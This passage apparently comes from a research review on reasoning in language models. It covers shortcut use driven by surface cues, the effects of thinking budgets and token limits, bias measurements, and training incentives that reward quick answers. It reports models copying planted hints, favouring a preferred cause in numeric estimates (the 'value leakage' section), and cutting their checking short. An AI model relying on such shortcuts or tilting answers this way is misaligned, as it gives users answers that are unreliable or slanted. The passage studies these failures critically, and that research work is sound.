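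These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed them. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompts greatly improved the scores, but every request contained a trap, so a prompt could also do this by making a model suspicious of all requests. The results with paired questions are a reason to add matching requests without traps.

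A study published in August 2026 looked for the missing condition inside two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. It used an earlier set of 100 scenarios with the same categories as the March benchmark and made four measurements:

- **Knowledge:** whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, can tell if the condition applies. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS.
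- **Symmetry:** whether the probe works equally well when the condition applies and when it doesn't. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for GPT-OSS.
- **Routing:** how closely the strength of the probe's signal follows the model's preference for the right answer. The correlations were only 0.13 and 0.22, where the researchers had set 0.30 as the minimum.
- **Repair:** whether the answer improves when the experimenters copy in a hidden state from a prompt that states the condition outright.

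In the repair test, the operation raised Qwen's preference for the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8, on the same logarithmic scale as the walking scores, but had no effect in GPT-OSS. When the condition didn't apply, the same operation changed Qwen's preference by only 0.8, so it hadn't simply pushed the model towards caution.

The researchers conclude that the models represent the condition internally but don't reliably use it. This is convincing for Qwen, because supplying a stronger version of the information changed the answer. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS, because a probe can pick up any difference between the two kinds of prompt. If one prompt mentions a gift card and the other a dirty car, the probe can distinguish them even if the model has never connected either with the need to drive.

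### Does more thinking help?

The August study also varied the thinking budget, so it is one of the few direct tests of whether extra thinking helps a model resist a surface cue. Its bias index is accuracy when the condition applies minus accuracy when it doesn't, so a high value means the model is cautious whether or not the condition applies. The first column shows results with thinking mode off, and the others show results for each thinking budget, in tokens.

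| Model | Baseline | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Something other than thinking must have changed between the baseline and the sweep, so we can't safely conclude from these figures that thinking makes models far more cautious or that the amount of thinking hardly matters. DeepSeek R1 always writes a chain of thought, and its interface has no budget setting, so the budget the researchers recorded for it had no effect. Its index still rose from 0.09 to 0.66.

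The grading is the most likely cause. R1's accuracy stayed at about 85% when the condition applied but fell from 76% to under 21% when it didn't. In September, Li and colleagues showed how a grader could produce such a drop. When they told a judge model about the condition and had it mark answers to questions where the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. On the new pairs, where a program read the choices, R1 was right 88% of the time when the condition was absent. The August results also include an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude.

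The thinking budgets also differed less than the column headings suggest. Claude's interface required at least 1,024 tokens, so its first two budgets were the same setting. For GPT-5.4, the researchers translated the four budgets into three effort levels. They didn't report how much thinking the models actually did, which may have been similar under most of these limits. The September paper didn't vary budgets, so we still don't know whether more thinking makes models more selective.

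In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to Qwen3-8B, a small model, 210 times under five sets of instructions, with thinking switched on in half the runs. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other six runs. It recommended walking in most runs even when the instructions said that the car was parked in the user's driveway.

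In the first version of this experiment, part of the apparent benefit of thinking came from replies that were cut off. With thinking on, the rate of wrong recommendations was between 45% and 95%, depending on the instructions. Jo had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and 35 of the thinking runs contained no recommendation. He read them and found that in 31, the model had hit the limit while still thinking. Only recommendations to walk were scored as wrong, so these unfinished replies counted as avoiding the error.

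Jo then reran all the thinking trials with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none of them hit it. The rate of wrong answers rose to between 85% and 100%, about the same as without thinking, so the large improvement had been an effect of the earlier limit. Thinking may still have a small benefit, because nine of the ten correct answers came from the 105 runs with thinking and one from the 105 without.

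One of Jo's examples shows that a model can write a long chain of thought and still take the shortcut. The model treated the question as a choice between two ways for a person to travel, and compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but didn't consider how the car would get there otherwise. It recommended walking.

Jo also tested whether the model was leaning towards walking before it wrote a recommendation, using a second model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", which suggests that those runs started with the shortcut and abandoned it late. The sample is tiny, and the second model's accuracy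 depends heavily on how the question is worded. When a recommendation to walk was already being written, it detected this in 11 of 16 cases if asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

The form of the answer can matter more than its length, but the same form doesn't always help. STAR, a format for interview answers, goes through situation, task, action and result. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only this format, and every reply mentioned that the car had to be there. With the same format inside two longer prompts written for a real product, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 trials. Jo's Qwen3-8B did worse with STAR and recommended walking every time. Neither study included a gift-card version, so it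 isn't clear that Sonnet learned from the format when not to drive.

### Where in the reasoning cues matter most

If a model starts with a shortcut and sometimes abandons it later, cues should have more influence on early steps than on late ones. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in PaLM 2, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, in *First Heuristic Then Rational*.

In a problem like theirs, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution takes three steps: Peggy has 5, Walter has 7 and Judy has 9. The detail about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it shares a name with the question, so a model that matches words may use it.

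In a set of school mathematics problems, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 used an irrelevant sentence more often when it shared a name with the question than when it had no special feature. The rate rose from 18% to 58% for PaLM 2 and from 21% to 36% for GPT-4.

To see when this happens, the researchers defined the distance to the answer, d, as the smallest number of steps still needed. In the apple problem, d starts at 3. Stating Peggy's apples reduces it to 2, and working out Walter's reduces it to 1. If the model works out the mother's apples instead of Walter's, d stays at 2, because the model is no closer to Judy's total.

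The main experiment used artificial problems with five steps. At each step, the researchers gave the model the correct reasoning so far and looked at which sentence it used next. One candidate was the right sentence and another was a distractor. Both mentioned the person from the previous step, but the distractor also had a misleading feature, such as a name from the question. The measure was

r = distractor choices / (distractor choices + right choices)

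A model choosing between the two at random would have an r of 0.5. The ratio was generally higher when d was larger, most clearly in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that models can look only a few steps ahead. On this account, a model matches words when the answer is too far away, and can choose the sentence that leads to the answer once it is closer.

This fits the apple problem well, since a model that has already worked out Walter's total needs to look only one step ahead to reach Judy's. The evidence for a trend is thin, though, because each model's curve has only three points. The researchers left out the first and last steps, partly because a model can find the last one simply by matching the name in the question.

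Reasoning models can go back and correct a bad first step, so the same pattern might do less harm in them. No later study seems to have repeated the measurement of d on such models, but two from 2026 are relevant. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on a mixture of direct reasoning and reasoning that backtracks. The first few tokens strongly influenced which style followed. Starting with "Let" instead of "To" could change the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning on the same question. The models' choice of style correlated with irrelevant features of the wording and not with the structure of the problem, so surface features still influenced the earliest step.

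*Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant text to problems and varied how closely it resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, reasoning models wrote more and got fewer answers right. Making the irrelevant text longer did not lengthen their reasoning, so the models weren't writing more just because they had more to read. The researchers think the models mistook similar text for useful information and tried to use it. As with position bias in long chains of thought, these results don't show that stopping sooner would have helped.

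## What changes when a model may think less or more

Researchers have to vary how much a model thinks to find out whether it would do better by stopping sooner. But a tight token limit can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so we need to understand those reasons first.

### Running out of tokens before the answer

Suppose a program stops a model partway through the coat problem, when the model has written only that 150 less 20% is 120. The model has made no mistake, but a grader that takes the last number in the text will record 120 dollars as its answer and mark it wrong. If the program asks for an answer instead, the model may be able to work out the second discount without writing it down and answer 108. The score of an unfinished chain of thought therefore depends partly on what the experimenter does when the model reaches the limit.

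*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the thinking and the answer share one token limit. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with its thinking mode on and off. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. With 512 tokens, it scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. When a chain of thought hit the limit, the researchers searched the text for an answer and used the last number if they found nothing better.

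They split the accuracy with thinking on into two parts:

accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × t

Here F is the share of chains of thought that finish within the limit, c is the accuracy of those that finish, and t is the accuracy of those the limit cuts off. With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were right, compared with 31.8% of the rest. The formula gives 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569, which matches the measured 56.9%.

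The match is no discovery, because the formula is true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge. Its use is in estimating the crossover budget, the limit at which thinking catches up. If n is the accuracy with thinking off, the two modes are equal when

F = (n − t) / (c − t)

At 512 tokens, this gives 61.3 / 67.2, or about 91%. Thinking would have caught up only if that share of the chains had finished, but only 37% did. On GSM8K, thinking caught up at about 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it was still behind at 2,048 tokens (54.8% against 68.4%) but slightly ahead at 4,096 (71.0% against 68.6%).

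The estimate is rough, because c and t also change with the limit. Easy problems tend to have short chains of thought, so the problems the model finishes within 512 tokens are mostly easy, which helps explain the 99%. A higher limit lets the model finish harder problems too, and it will get more of those wrong.

The length of a model's chain of thought explains its loss under a token limit better than model size does, although Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more. At 512 tokens, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 36 points, Qwen3.5-9B's by 78 and Qwen3.5-27B's by 77. The loss was much larger in the newer Qwen3.5 generation, which writes longer chains of thought, and tripling the size within that generation barely changed it. In a separate sample of 120 problems, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points, about the same as Qwen3-8B.

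### Short solutions and direct answers

With thinking off, a model may still write out its work. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B wrote 152 tokens on average in this mode, enough to solve a school mathematics problem in steps. In a pilot with 200 problems, it scored 94% with a limit of 512 tokens but 12% with a limit of 64. The paper therefore compares short chains of thought with long ones, and doesn't show that a direct answer beats a truncated chain of thought.

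In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the thinking section of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to writing a solution. With a budget of about 700 tokens, this method scored 51.3% on AMC 2023, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 28.9% for normal thinking.

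Unlike Nie and colleagues, these researchers made the model give a final answer when it reached the limit. Normal thinking still did worse, so missing answers can't explain the whole gap. A likely reason is that a model uses its thinking section to try out approaches, recheck them and go back, so after 700 tokens it may not have got far with any of them. A model that has to write a solution at once follows one approach through.

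With a larger budget of around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking got more first attempts right than skipping the thinking section. With no limit, skipping it used between a fifth and half as many tokens as normal thinking. It did equally well on two sets of formal proofs but got fewer first attempts right on the other benchmarks. On coding, unlike the other benchmarks, normal thinking was ahead even at low budgets. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the thinking section saved few tokens on coding problems.

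In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more evidence that order matters. They tested 30 open models on GSM8K and MATH-500, stopped each one 25 tokens before its output limit, told it that time was up and asked for the answer. This worked better than cutting off the output, on both datasets and with every style of prompt.

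One prompt told the model to reason step by step, and another told it to answer quickly and then verify. With a limit of 150 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 88.8% when it answered first and 56.3% when it reasoned step by step. With 50 tokens, the scores were 57.6% and 36.2%. The model could evidently solve many of these problems with very little writing, but when it reasoned step by step, it often ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. With enough tokens to finish, it scored 95.9% step by step.

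### What a truncated chain of thought contains

An unfinished chain of thought may contain enough to answer the question even if the model that wrote it answers wrongly. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, using about 15,400 chains of thought from seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut the chains at fixed points, then either made the original model answer or showed another model the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of thinking.

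One of these readers was Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options in a single forward pass and writes nothing. Another was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which was tested both as this kind of chooser and as an ordinary model writing a short answer. The table shows average accuracy. If a chain finished before the cut, its own answer was used.

| Tokens before the cut | Original model | Luna, choosing | Luna, writing | Jev |
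|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 72.9% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.1% | 77.0% |

The first row shows direct answers, given without thinking. Allowing 500 tokens of thinking raised the original models' accuracy by 12 points, partly because some chains had finished by then. Truncated thinking therefore beat no thinking, as long as the models were then asked for an answer.

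At 1,500 tokens, Jev beat the original models by 4.1 points overall and by 8.6 points on the questions where the cut interrupted the thinking. Much of this lead came from Jev's own ability to answer the questions, since it scored 68.0% without seeing any thinking, compared with the original models' 53.4%. The lead therefore doesn't show that the original models left a lot of useful work unused.

Luna is a fairer comparison because it started from almost the same level as the original models. At 1,500 tokens it was ahead by only about one point, or two on the questions with interrupted thinking, and by 4,000 tokens it was slightly behind. Some of this small lead may come from how the researchers asked for the answer, since Jev's lead fell from 4.1 to 2.9 points when they left out two models that had used a less strict procedure. So a truncated chain of thought can contain a little more than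 the model that wrote it gets out of it, but the evidence that it contains much more is weak.

Seeing only part of a chain of thought can also mislead a model. When Luna answered after seeing the first tenth of a chain, it corrected 10.2% of its answers and changed 7.4% from right to wrong. After seeing the full chain, it corrected 24.2% and changed 5.1% from right to wrong.

Nie and colleagues found a larger gain on 106 hard MATH-500 problems where every chain of thought ran past 1,024 tokens. Reading the answer from the truncated text gave 10.4% accuracy, while passing that text back to the model with thinking off gave 35.8%. The second method allowed the model up to 256 more tokens, so it could keep working on the problem as well as report what it had found.

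### Unfinished work and shortcuts

Much of the accuracy that models lose under a token limit is lost because they don't finish. A model may have worked out the answer without stating it, and asking for the answer then recovers the loss. If it still has steps to do, only more tokens will help. The size of this second loss depends on the subject. In the study by Wang, Xue and colleagues, models scored 94.1% on MedQA, a medical exam, with 1,500 tokens and 95.1% when they could finish. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they scored 72.9% with 1,500 tokens and 88.3% when they could finish. The early thinking on GPQA-Diamond also did not help Jev, whose accuracy changed by −0.4 points with the first tenth of the chain and by +10.9 points at the end.

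These studies planted no cues, so they can't show how often a model uses a shortcut when its thinking is tightly limited. A wrong answer could be a guess, a half-finished result such as 120 dollars for the coat, or a response to something in the prompt. To separate these causes, an experimenter could put the same hint on the right option and then on a wrong one, and calculate the cue-driven share at several thinking limits. If a tighter limit lowers accuracy by 30 points but leaves the cue-driven share unchanged, the loss probably comes from unfinished work. If the share rises from 2 to 20 points, the model has started relying on the hint.

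The experimenter would have to count missing answers separately. In Jo's car-wash experiment, a low limit seemed to keep the model from taking the shortcut only because the unfinished replies contained no recommendation.

### Prompts that tell the model to hurry

Telling a model to hurry avoids these problems, because the model still ends its reasoning on its own. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested urgent prompts, which made little difference on easy questions but seemed to improve accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

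| Model | Normal prompt | Urgent prompt | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | −1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | −7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | −6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | −0.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | −7.5% |

The researchers count five improvements out of six, with Llama 3.1 8B getting worse. But they appear to have swapped that model's changes in accuracy and tokens, so all six scores rose, three of them by less than half a point. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and each model answered them five times per prompt, so chance could produce a difference of up to about four points. Even the two largest gains are therefore only suggestive.

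None of the models came close to running out of tokens either. QwQ-32B still wrote more than 6,300 tokens per question when told to hurry, so the experiment provides very little evidence about what happens when a model has hardly any time to think.

### Six biases at four thinking budgets

In people, psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower reasoning can correct. If the same were true of language models, more thinking should make them less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, by Obada Kraishan, tests this with 30 short business scenarios, five for each of six biases:

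- **Anchoring:** an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.
- **Framing:** a choice changes when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains.
- **Loss aversion:** a loss counts for more than an equal gain.
- **Escalation of commitment:** past investment keeps a failing plan going.
- **Availability:** something seems likely because examples come easily to mind.
- **Confirmation bias:** evidence for an existing belief gets too much weight.

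Each scenario has a control version and a version with the bias built in, and the model answers both on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers to the biased and control versions, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people show. If an anchor moves the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.16. Kraishan also used the size of the score without its sign, so that a shift in either direction counts as bias.

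The study covered seven models from four families, each with at least one reasoning and one non-reasoning version or setting. Kraishan ran every version of every scenario ten times at each budget, making 12,350 calls in total. He discarded 1,300 of them because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking model kept thinking when instructed not to.

The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four families. The average difference in the size of the score was 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), which is not statistically significant (p = .157). The non-reasoning scores in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen families were between 0.24 and 0.29, so the interval is consistent with a fairly large average harm from reasoning but only a very small benefit.

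That average is hard to interpret because it includes loss aversion, where the models shifted strongly in the opposite direction to people (mean score −0.586). Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who chose the option with the highest expected value would produce this reversal. If so, the two versions differ in something relevant to the decision, and a large score doesn't necessarily indicate bias. Random variation also slightly inflates the size of the score, because even an unbiased model would rarely give exactly the same average answer to both versions.

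### Requested and realised thinking

Kraishan had to check how many thinking tokens the models actually used before testing whether bias fell as thinking increased. The table shows the average per call under each requested budget.

| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
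| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the thinking budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, increased Claude's actual thinking by 42% and the other models' by less than 10%. All requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them to different companies. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converted the budgets to effort levels, which all produced about the same amount of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 didn't stay within the limit, and 79% of R1's calls exceeded 1,024 tokens when that was the limit.

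Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used rather than the requested budget. The size of the bias did not fall reliably in any model as thinking increased. It rose in GPT-5.1 (p = .018), but that model used either no thinking tokens or about 117 on average, so this result only compares thinking with not thinking.

Claude gives the clearest result because its weights stayed the same while its thinking varied from none to several hundred tokens. The size of its bias stayed about the same across that range. R1 and Qwen3 thought for longer, but changing their thinking budgets barely changed how long they thought, so much of the variation in length came from the scenarios and from chance.

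### Anchoring

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly appeared in the same direction as in people. Its mean score was 0.163, which is a shift of 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, or 1.89 standard deviations above zero. All seven models showed it, and more thinking didn't reduce it.

The anchor is a cue, and a model can use it even when it has enough tokens to think longer. Estimates in business scenarios often have no exact answer that more calculation would find, so a longer chain of thought may give the model nothing better to rely on. If the model starts from the anchor and adjusts, more adjustments won't necessarily remove the anchor's influence.

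Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result was just short of significance (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a simple test that counts the direction of each change could not have reached the usual .05 threshold, since it gives p = .063 even when all five move the same way.

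Five scenarios per bias are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit of thinking for any one bias. All 30 scenarios together make a large average benefit unlikely, but a reduction in one bias could cancel out an increase in another. Since no model averaged more than about 3,400 thinking tokens on any scenario, the results don't show whether much longer thinking would help.

### Tasks where longer thinking does harm

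*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) reports tasks on which more thinking made models do worse. In one, the model has to count the fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities or irrelevant lines of Python code.

They varied thinking in two ways. In the imposed condition, they told the model how much to think, using keywords such as "think harder" and a token budget, or effort levels for OpenAI's models. In the natural condition, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. This table shows how accuracy changed as the chain of thought got longer.

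| Distractor and model | Imposed length | Natural variation |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Probabilities, o3 | Stable | Slight fall |
| Python code, Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| Python code, DeepSeek-R1 | No clear change | No clear change |
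| Python code, o3 | Rise | Mixed |

Claude did worse in the imposed condition, which is good evidence that asking for more thinking can hurt performance. Claude's chains of thought suggest that this happened because, after noticing the simple answer, it went back to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

DeepSeek-R1's much larger fall is weaker evidence, because it appeared only in the natural condition. Comparing five answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason some were longer. But a bad start may make an attempt both longer and wrong, and cutting such an attempt short wouldn't necessarily have produced the right answer.

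The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise*, which also ranked five answers to each question by length. Without irrelevant text, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added irrelevant text that closely resembled the question, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks in every model they tested. The added text may have caused both the length and the errors.

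Another task from Gema and colleagues used familiar wording as a cue. The prompt gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and began the complicated calculation that normally goes with it. In the imposed condition, adding more distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognise. So a model can take a shortcut and still think for a long time if the cue suggests a long procedure.

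In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but as its thinking budget rose, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The effect varied between models, and Qwen3-32B improved with more thinking. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

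These results show that longer thinking can strengthen the effect of a misleading cue, but not how often this happens. The researchers designed the tasks to find such cases. On the fruit question, models were nearly perfect with little or no thinking, so their accuracy could hardly improve. Longer thinking did not cause this problem on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences added.

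### When the first estimate determines the length

*Value Leakage* shows in detail how natural variation in length can mislead. In its main experiment, a user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a threshold, the money goes to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other prompts reverse this. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when there is no bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. The bias score is

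bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of its estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

In most models, the longest chains of thought had the least bias. In Claude Opus 4.7, this held within eight of the nine questions, so differences between the questions don't explain it. But in every model, the first estimate in the chain of thought was less biased than the final answer.

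Both can be true because models tend to think longer when their first estimate falls on the side they disfavour. At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended on the good side 92% of the time after a good first estimate and 48% of the time after a bad one.

Suppose that half of the first estimates fall on each side, and that all the bad ones lead to long chains of thought. The first estimates then have no overall bias, but the final answers have a bias of 0.40, because revision moves almost half of the bad estimates to the good side and few of the good ones to the bad side. Thinking creates the bias in this example, yet longer thinking would appear to reduce it, because the bias is 0.84 in the short chains and −0.04 in the long ones. The link between long chains of thought and more position bias needs the same caution, for similar reasons.

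The effort setting avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses it before the model makes its first estimate. Higher effort lowered the bias, both in the donation bet and in a task where models had to choose at random between leisure activities. This is better evidence that more thinking can help, although the setting may change how a model thinks as well as how much.

*BiasTrace* (2026) found a similar benefit in GPT-OSS-120B on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The model gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low effort, especially on questions about age. Unlike the anchoring scenarios, BBQ's questions have right answers, and often the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A little thinking may be enough for the model to notice that. Its chains of thought averaged only 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, and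 at least half of those at low effort were empty, so the result is close to a comparison of no thinking with a sentence or two.

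## Why models cut their own thinking short

A model may stop thinking early even when nobody has limited its tokens, largely because training can reward a quick answer as much as a careful one, and sometimes more.

### How an easy rule hides a harder one

Training adjusts a model towards whatever predicts the right answer. If an easy feature usually predicts it, the model tends to learn that feature first and then gains little from learning a harder rule. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

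Suppose a model trains on 100 questions about whether to walk or drive somewhere. The distance alone gives the right answer in 90 of them, but not in the other ten, such as the trip to the car wash, because the errand needs the car. A rule that checks both the distance and the errand is always right, but it is harder to learn because the model can't read it straight from the prompt.

The standard training method pushes the model on each question in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the right answer. Suppose there are 90 ordinary questions and 10 exceptions. At the start, p is 0.5 on every question, so the total push towards the full rule is 100 × 0.5 = 50. Once the model has learned to go by distance, p might be 0.95 on the ordinary questions and 0.05 on the exceptions. The total push is then 90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95 = 14, less than a third of the original.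 If all 100 questions were ordinary, it would be 5, and the data would contain no evidence that distance was the wrong rule.

The experiment with arithmetic modulo 38 fits this account, since the models skipped steps more often where writing 0 was rarely a mistake.

### Rewards for the final answer

Reinforcement learning can also preserve a shortcut. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes attempts like those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard setup in *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts per problem, where a correct, finished answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

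The model might attempt the coat problem eight times with a hint that correctly points to C, calculating the price in four attempts, copying the hint in two and getting the answer wrong in two. The average reward would be 0.75, and each of the six correct attempts would score 0.25 above it, so training would strengthen copying as much as calculating. If all eight attempts were right, each would score the average and training would change nothing, so it never corrects a shortcut that always works in training.

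This reward doesn't penalize models for using more tokens, so it explains why they keep taking shortcuts better than it explains why their thinking gets shorter. A model can copy the hint and still write several pages. Shorter thinking must have another cause, such as a penalty on length or a limit on how long each attempt may be. Developers have reason to use these because the compute needed for training can grow with the square of the length of the attempts.

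### A price on every token

A simple length penalty makes the reward equal to accuracy minus λ times the number of tokens, where λ is the price of one token. Suppose a shortcut is right 70% of the time and takes 50 tokens, while full reasoning is right 90% of the time and takes 2,000. The average rewards are

shortcut: 0.70 − 50λ

full reasoning: 0.90 − 2,000λ

They are equal when 1,950λ = 0.20, so λ is about 0.0001. Above that price, training favours the shortcut.

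| Price per token (λ) | Reward for the shortcut | Reward for full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 0.00005 | 0.698 | 0.800 |
| 0.0001 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| 0.0002 | 0.690 | 0.500 |

The model doesn't have to use the same method on every question, though. Suppose two thirds of the questions are easy, and the shortcut gets 95% of those right but only 20% of the hard ones, which still averages 70%. Full reasoning gets 90% of both kinds right. The shortcut is then better on easy questions whatever the value of λ, but full reasoning is better on hard ones until λ reaches 0.70/1,950, or about 0.00036.

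At a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the best policy is therefore to use the shortcut on easy questions and reason through the hard ones. This gets 93% right with an average of 700 tokens, for a reward of 0.79. That reward is higher than either method earns alone, and the policy is also more accurate than always reasoning. So a length penalty doesn't have to cause lazy reasoning, provided the model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones. If it relies on a surface feature to do this, it will take the shortcut on questions like the car wash, which only look easy.

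### Where the comparison with human effort fails

The mixed policy is an example of what psychologists and computer scientists call resource rationality. On this theory, a good thinker with limited computation chooses a strategy by weighing its expected result against the time and computation it takes, and stops when another step would improve the result too little to justify the extra effort. People do something like this when they check a tax return more carefully than a shopping list. A quick guess is therefore sometimes the right choice, even if a longer method would be more accurate.

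The comparison with people fails partly because a person who thinks longer loses time, while a model loses nothing by writing more when it answers a user. The user pays for the extra tokens and may be happy to. The length penalty applied only during training, but the tendency to stop early that it produced remains in the weights, whatever the user would prefer.

The length of a model's thinking also doesn't always match what a problem needs. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests of ten reasoning models on 40 tasks, each in 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most of the models thought longer as the tasks got harder, despite the headline. But they didn't follow the expected pattern on compound questions, which should take about as much thinking as their two component tasks combined. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 300 more tokens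 to square a number than to add numbers and square the sum.

The researchers trained a small model on solutions in which the length for a combined problem was closer to the sum of the lengths for its parts. The model's deviation from the expected length fell by 40.5%, and it improved on all six benchmarks. This suggests that poor allocation of effort had been lowering its accuracy somewhat. However, two problems can share some of their work, so the exact sum isn't always the right target.

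Irrelevant text changes how long a model thinks, which is the clearest departure from the theory. In *Reasoning Shift*, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 12,927 thinking tokens on GPQA-Diamond questions asked alone, but 3,334 when each question followed an unrelated one in the same conversation. Its accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 88.7%, so the extra thinking had helped very little. GPT-OSS-120B also thought much less when a long passage of Shakespeare came before the question, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. The shorter thinking may well have contributed to that drop, though the passage could also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

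Most of the reduction came after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work. To see whether the extra text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model generate 64 new ones. The model ended its thinking 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It also wrote "Wait" about half as often with the irrelevant text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must have come from the prompt. The problem was no easier and the answer no more certain, so under the theory the model had no good reason to stop sooner.

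### Training under a fixed limit

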